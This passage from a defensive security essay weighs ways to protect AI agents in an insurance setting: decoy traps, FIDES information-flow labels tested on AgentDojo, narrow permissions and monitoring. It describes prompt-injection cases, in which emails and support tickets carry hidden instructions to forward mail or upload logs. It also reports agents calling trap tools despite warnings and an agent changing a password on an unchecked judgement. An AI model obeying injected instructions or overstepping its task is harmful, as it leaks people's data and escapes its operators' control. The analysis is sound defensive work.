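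Those 485 runs can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 0.79% per run, the 95% upper bound. At a base rate of one run in 10,000, that rate would mean a precision of about 1%. The true bound is probably higher, because the runs repeated 97 tasks five times each. The detection rate is also rough, because the paper's counts of successful attacks differ between comparisons. About two-thirds of the detections on this model came from the list of approved values, which is a fixed rule, not a decoy.

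Knowing about a trap doesn't reliably protect an attacker. Some injected instructions warned agents that a fake tool was a trap, yet agents called the fake tools 87 times. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites similar work by Prinos and colleagues, in which agents kept acting on traps they claimed to have recognised. But a tool with an openly malicious name would rarely catch an overeager agent, which has no reason to send data to an attacker's server.

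### A rule that follows the data

A system that enforces data-flow rules labels data by source and sensitivity, keeps the labels attached as an agent uses the data, and blocks forbidden combinations. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES, built by Microsoft researchers.

Suppose a handler asks an agent to summarise her three latest emails about a claim and send the summary to her team leader. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward her mail to a stranger. FIDES would handle the request as follows:

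1. The email tool returns the messages with two labels. One records whether an outsider could have written the text, and the other lists who may read it. The handler's own request counts as trusted.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted text in its memory and shows the planning model, which chooses the tool calls, only a placeholder. The hidden instruction never reaches that model.
3. The planning model asks a second, isolated model to summarise the stored text. The second model has no tools, so the hidden instruction could spoil the summary but couldn't send anything.
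4. The summary inherits the labels of its sources. It is untrusted if any source was, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one email and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may receive a summary of both.
5. Before the message goes out, FIDES checks that the decision to send it and the choice of recipient came from trusted text, and that the recipient may read the summary. If either check fails, the message does not go out, and the agent can try another plan.

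The planning model can request the stored text, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, which rules out most consequential actions. For a task such as "book a meeting if one of these emails asks for one", the isolated model can return only yes or no. An attacker could still cause the wrong answer, but one word is too short to carry new instructions.

Labels pass from a source to whatever the agent writes from it, so rewording doesn't remove them. When the insurer's agent told a builder about a claimant's back surgery, a DLP tool had no number or phrase to match. FIDES would block the email because the builder was not authorised to read the medical report. It would also block a harmless email about furniture if the report had been in the agent's context when it wrote the email, since the software can't detect which parts of the input the model used.

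### What FIDES stops and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with prompt injections. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that, in the researchers' judgment, the benchmark had scored wrongly.

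The researchers labelled a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were guaranteed to be correct. The zero therefore shows that FIDES enforces its rules, but not that a company could label its own data this well.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
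| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Average completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less.

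A better model can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right next step depended on the content of the data. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the rules are meant to prevent. An insurer would face the same conflict whenever a handler told an agent to "do what the customer asks in this email".

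Rassul and Rashid report that CaMeL, another system from 2025 that tracks which data influenced each tool call, reduced task completion from 84% to 77%.

A fixed rule can be applied without estimating the base rate, but the base rate still affects how many innocent sessions the rule blocks for each attack it stops. Suppose a rule stops every attack and also blocks one innocent session in ten. If one session in 10,000 is attacked, the rule blocks about 1,000 innocent sessions for each attack. If blocking an innocent session costs £1 in lost work, the rule is worth using to prevent a £50,000 leak, because the lost work totals about £1,000. At £200 per session, the total is about £200,000, which is more than the leak would cost.

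### Where the errors return

The rules depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely. In the insurer's case, that label would stop the handler from sending the summary to her team leader unless the team leader had received all three emails. A company could also let a prompt-injection classifier upgrade documents from untrusted to trusted, which would allow some work that the rules would otherwise block. But if the classifier missed one in ten injected documents, the rules would treat the instructions in those documents as trusted.

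FIDES also doesn't prevent indirect leaks. Suppose an agent emails a back specialist only when a medical report mentions surgery. The email may contain nothing confidential, but anyone who sees that it was sent learns that the report mentions surgery. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would bar an agent from using most tools that outsiders can observe once it had read anything confidential.

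Letting users override a rule that refuses a transfer brings back human error, because the protection then depends on how carefully they read the request. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the insurer's handlers did no better, a rule that caught every forbidden transfer would stop only about one in seven. Costa and colleagues identify this problem, confirmation fatigue, as a weakness of defences that rely on asking people.

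### Access for one task

Narrower permissions reduce the harm from misuse that no detector catches. Suppose the storm-summary agent's account can open all 200,000 of the insurer's claims, but the agent needs only 600 for tonight's task. The insurer could issue a permission that covers those 600 and expires in the morning. If monitoring misses 80% of misuses and each missed misuse takes every claim the account can open, the narrower permission cuts the average loss per misuse from 160,000 claims to 480 with the same detector.

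Narrower permissions also leave fewer events to monitor. If 9,500 of the insurer's 10,000 daily sessions cannot send data outside the company, a detector for outgoing transfers has to check only the other 500. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per session, its false alerts fall from 40 a day to two.

Errico and colleagues suggest which permission to remove. They describe a "lethal trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison, in which an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. In their example, a customer's support ticket contains instructions for an agent to collect the company's logs and upload them to a web address. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft. However, an agent that reads customers' emails but can't send anything outside the company can't reply to them.

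If the insurer caps volume, it should count records rather than tool calls, since a limit of 1,000 calls does little if a single call can export 50,000 claims. Errico and colleagues warn that limits on the rate of requests may fail for a similar reason, because one request can set off actions in several services. Even a cap of 1,000 records would not affect a thief who takes 50.

Official guidance favours caution but leaves the details to each organisation. CISA (2026) listed privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than intended, among the main risks when it announced the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks.

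Tight limits block some legitimate work. If the insurer's list of permitted files omitted something necessary in 3% of the 500 daily runs, 15 runs a day would stall. If each stalled run took ten minutes of a handler's time, the total would be two and a half hours a day. Real systems can block much more. Rassul and Rashid cite Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's task. It let through only about 2% of attacks but blocked roughly 30% of legitimate requests.

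Agents are also more likely to overstep when a task stalls, so an agent with narrow permissions needs a quick way to request more access. Someone then has to review those requests and will get tired, as other reviewers do.

### Misuse that stays within its permissions

Ghifiardi's experiment gives some support to the argument that an organisation can stop monitoring if its permissions and data-flow rules work. Attacking agents exported the records in all 20 sessions when the debugging page exposed the real key, but in none of 20 when the page was removed and none of 20 when it was replaced with a decoy. The test therefore measured no extra prevention from the decoy, but the decoy did identify the attacking agents, which removing the page could not do. With only 20 sessions in each group, the attacks' true success rate after either change could still be as high as 16%.

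The argument fails when the misuse involves no forbidden action, because all three measures can work as designed while the insurer still loses the data. Suppose a handler asks her agent to summarise the medical reports in her own caseload, then reads the summary to a buyer over the phone. The agent needs only the files for that task, so the narrow permission allows every read and the agent has no reason to open a decoy. FIDES treats the handler's request as trusted and sends the summary to her because she is an authorised reader.

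An agent can also do the wrong thing within the rules. In one of the AgentDojo banking tasks, the user asked for a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious without looking at its description, and changed the password. FIDES allowed this because the amount was trusted data. The benchmark counted the task as a success, but if the large payment had been an ordinary one, the agent would have changed the password for no reason. An agent could also send a claimant's psychiatric history to an approved doctor who needs only the back scan, without breaking any rule about who may read it.

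Organisations also use monitoring to discover when their preventive controls have stopped working. The fault that let Copilot summarise confidential emails lasted at least 20 days, even though the companies had set the rule and labels correctly.

Prevention makes the remaining alerts harder to interpret. Suppose rules and permissions stop 90 of the 100 misuses in every million sessions. If the other ten touch decoys as often as before, there are two true alerts and about ten false ones, and precision drops from 67% to 17%. It would probably drop further, because misuse within granted access seldom involves searching where decoys are placed. An insurer that judged its decoys by precision alone might remove them when their precision had fallen because its other controls were working. To find the remaining misuse, it would have to compare what people and agents read with the work they were given,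 and audit a random sample of sessions that raised no alert.
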